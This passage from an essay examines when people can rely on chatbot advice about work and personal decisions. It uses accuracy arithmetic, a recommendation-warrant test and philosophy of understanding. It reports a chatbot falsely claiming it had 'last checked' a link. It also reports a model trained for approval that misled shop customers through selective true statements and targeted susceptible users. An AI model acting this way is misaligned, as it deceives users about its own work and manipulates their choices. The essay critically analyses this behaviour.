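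Users often treat a chatbot as if it were accountable for what it says. Erdal's master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), examined 24 conversations in which people noticed that a chatbot was wrong. The title quotes a user to whom ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong web address. ChatGPT apologised and said the link might have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked. Erdal calls this performative accountability, because ChatGPT gives the explanation the user demanded without any memory of what produced the error. Twenty-four conversations chosen for their errors can't show how common this is, but such an explanation gives the user no extra reason to rely on the next answer.

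### When understanding matters

If "trust" means reliance, we can sometimes trust a thing that doesn't understand, though people often assume we can't. A thermometer understands nothing and is usually right about the temperature. Understanding also doesn't make an adviser trustworthy. A swindler selling a worthless investment to a retired teacher may know exactly how much she fears outliving her savings, and use that to cheat her.

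An adviser's understanding can matter a great deal in unfamiliar cases. A chatbot that has only learned which advice usually follows which kind of message may fail when a case resembles the usual ones but differs in an important way. A thermometer's maker can state the range of temperatures it measures, but nobody can say in the same way which marriage or work problems a chatbot gives reliable advice about.

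Suppose that a chatbot's advice is right in 95 per cent of ordinary cases and 50 per cent of unusual ones, and that one case in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

or 90.5 per cent. That is the wrong figure for someone whose case is unusual, because she has only an even chance of good advice. Out of 1,000 users, 45 of the 900 with ordinary cases get bad advice, and so do 50 of the 100 with unusual ones. More than half of the mistakes therefore fall on a tenth of the users.

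Often a person doesn't know whether her case is unusual. If she thinks the chance is u, she should expect the advice to be right with a probability of

0.95 − 0.45u

Suppose a second chatbot is right 85 per cent of the time in both kinds of case. Its average is lower, but she should prefer it if she thinks there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that her case is unusual. The choice resembles the one between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, except that here someone may lose her job if the answer is wrong.

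The people who ask for advice may also have unusual cases more often than the people in a test, because someone with an ordinary problem can often settle it with common sense or a friend's help. If half of those who write to the first chatbot have unusual cases, its advice is right only 72.5 per cent of the time. The chatbot would be much more useful if it could recognise those cases and say so, because its advice would be right 95 per cent of the time when it gave no warning.

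### Testing a single recommendation

An average also can't tell a user whether one particular recommendation deserves reliance. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to test this when nobody can look up the right answer. It applies to choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and has four stages:

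1. Put the same question to the model ten more times.
2. Reword it, swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse.
3. Ask about narrower cases, such as engineering students.
4. Ask about broader or neighbouring cases, such as high-school students.

A recommendation has no warrant if it changes at either of the first two stages. It has conditional warrant if it first changes at the third, because it holds for the question as asked but not for every more specific case. It has basic warrant if it changes only at the fourth, and strong warrant if it never changes.

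To check the method, Vardi and Sedoc used 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed to represent the four categories. Questions meant to have more warrant got higher ratings on average, and the trend was statistically significant for five of the six models. On another 100 questions, people tended to agree with one another more when a model's recommendation had a higher rating. This held for all seven models tested and was significant for six, and the ratings captured information that the models' stated confidence did not.

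The rule is strict. If a sound recommendation had a 5 per cent chance of changing by accident in each of eight narrower cases, it would fail the third stage about a third of the time. The researchers therefore also count the changes at each stage.

A bigger limitation is that consistent advice can still be wrong. The assistant in Mikros's example kept recommending divorce whatever details people added, so it might well have received a high rating, but this lack of change was what worried him. A failed test can be more useful to someone seeking advice. If a chatbot answers "stay or resign?" with "stay" in general but "resign" for a person with six months' savings, the desk writer has learned that the advice depends on her savings.

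Explanations and citations may be weaker reasons to rely on advice. Biswas and Lin cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions, and in which citations increased trust even when the sources gave little support.

### Right answers and reasons

Moral advice raises another problem, because being told the right answer may not be enough. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. A reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him without thinking about it further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. Understanding would include being able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar cases.

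Hills thinks this matters because people ought to be able to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. If a chatbot correctly tells the desk writer that her husband was wrong to dismiss her worry, she still can't explain to him why, or judge whether she would be wrong to dismiss his worries about money.

The usual objection is that people sometimes judge so badly that they should defer to someone else. The desk writer is involved in the quarrel and may be too angry to be fair, so deferring could prevent an injustice even if it left her without understanding.

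Hills's argument is mainly about the person who receives the advice, so it doesn't prove that the adviser has to understand anything. A book of ethics, for example, can give good reasons. But a book can't respond when the desk writer objects that her husband has never met her manager, and an adviser that doesn't grasp the reasons may respond badly. She can still judge a chatbot's reasons on their merits, as long as she doesn't treat them as a record of how it decided.

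### What each view allows

The main accounts of understanding lead to different rules for relying on advice.

| View | Advice a person may rely on | What would warrant it | What the user must supply or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots understand nothing | Standard information and routine advice | A good record on cases like the user's | Whether the case is routine, and any fact that would be costly to get wrong |
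| Understanding is an ability | Advice on the kinds of case in which the chatbot has proved accurate | Tests with changed, incomplete and unusual descriptions | Whether those tests covered cases like this one |
| Understanding is having the right internal model | Advice that depends on how the facts fit together, including in some unusual cases | Evidence that the model represents the relevant facts and causes, and that these affect its advice | Facts left out or misreported |
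| Understanding requires the right origin | The same advice that other evidence supports | The same evidence; claims to understand this person's life would also need real contact with it | Documents, other people's accounts and news of what happened next |
| Understanding requires experience | Information and plans, and descriptions of feelings that have proved accurate | Comparison with what people in that state report | Whether she wants accuracy or the company of someone who has felt the same |

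The sceptical view in the first row allows more reliance than sceptics sometimes suggest. Someone who thinks a chatbot understands nothing can still use it for anything it reliably gets right. But she can't treat a thoughtful tone as evidence that it will also get an unusual case right.

On an ability-based view, "Don't rely on it" follows almost by definition from "It doesn't understand." This view takes understanding to mean performing well across a wide range of cases, so a chatbot that lacks understanding performs badly in some of them. A person may still rely on the chatbot in the other cases, as long as she knows which they are.

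On a model-based view, the same inference is probabilistic. A chatbot that represents who knew what, and when, is more likely to give good advice about an unusual quarrel than one that only matches phrases. But this helps only if the representation affects the advice, and training for approval can weaken that effect, much as it did in the virtual shop.

If understanding requires a certain origin or experience, a chatbot's lack of understanding doesn't show that its advice is wrong. These two views are more relevant to trust, and to claims such as "I know what you're going through". A person who has lost her job may reasonably want an adviser who has also lost one, even if a chatbot would predict her feelings more accurately.

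### A better model of the user

A chatbot that represented its user better could give her more suitable advice but could also manipulate her more effectively. If it represents that the husband's remark hurt the desk writer, it can avoid repeating the insult. It can also tell her that only someone who didn't respect her would have said it, which may push her towards leaving both her job and her marriage.

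Someone can manipulate a person with true statements, and it helps to know what that person cares about. In the virtual shop, the model sometimes misled customers with true information, for example by mentioning a product's good points and leaving out the feature they had asked about. Liang and colleagues estimate that the harm this did to customers' choices nearly doubled after the training.

A chatbot that knows a user better is good for her only if its training and instructions also serve her interests. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model rewarded for approval learned to treat a small group of susceptible users differently, which shows how harmful such knowledge can be. Baier suggested testing trust between people by asking whether it would survive if each knew what the other was relying on. A user's trust would fail this test if it depended on her not knowing that the company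 profits from her loneliness.

Users can partly control the information a chatbot has. Facts about the situation, such as savings and dates, mostly help it give better advice. A statement such as "I'm inclined to go" mostly shows it which answer would please the user. The distinction isn't perfect, because good advice also depends on what a person values. The desk writer could say that she needs a steady income until her daughter leaves school without saying which answer she hopes for.

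### Notice periods, missing facts, the husband and Friday

The message about the desk calls for several kinds of advice, and a chatbot deserves different amounts of reliance for each.

Asking a chatbot to explain notice periods is closest to using an instrument. The desk writer has to say which country she works in and how long she has been in her job, then check the answer against her contract. By law, an employee in Britain who has worked somewhere for a month must normally give at least a week's notice, but many contracts require more. She can rely on a chatbot for this even if it understands nothing, because its error rate on such questions can be measured and she can find a mistake before it does harm.

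A chatbot can also help by listing the facts that her message leaves out. She can easily judge each suggestion once she sees it. If the list includes whether the manager knows who reported him, she will see at once why that matters, and she can dismiss a pointless item in a few seconds. The greater risk is that the list leaves something out and she doesn't notice. To catch omissions, she could ask a friend to make a list too, or ask the chatbot which new fact would change its advice.

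Judging the husband calls for much more caution. The chatbot has only one remark of his, reported by his wife, who resents it, while she has years of evidence about him. It could reasonably suggest that he is worried about money, wants to calm her down, or often dismisses what she says, but it has no basis for choosing among these, however well it represents what she wrote. It may help most by suggesting a question for her to ask him, because his answer would give her information she and the chatbot both lack.

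The decision to resign depends on all of these matters, and she may not be able to reverse it. She shouldn't rely on a chatbot's verdict, but she could ask it for the strongest reasons to stay and to leave, see which facts change the answer, and take those facts to a union representative or an employment lawyer, who would be accountable for bad advice. Unless another offer expires on Friday, waiting a week would probably do her little harm. She would still have to decide how much income she would give up to get away from this manager, and the chatbot's answer to that would only be a guess based on what she has written.
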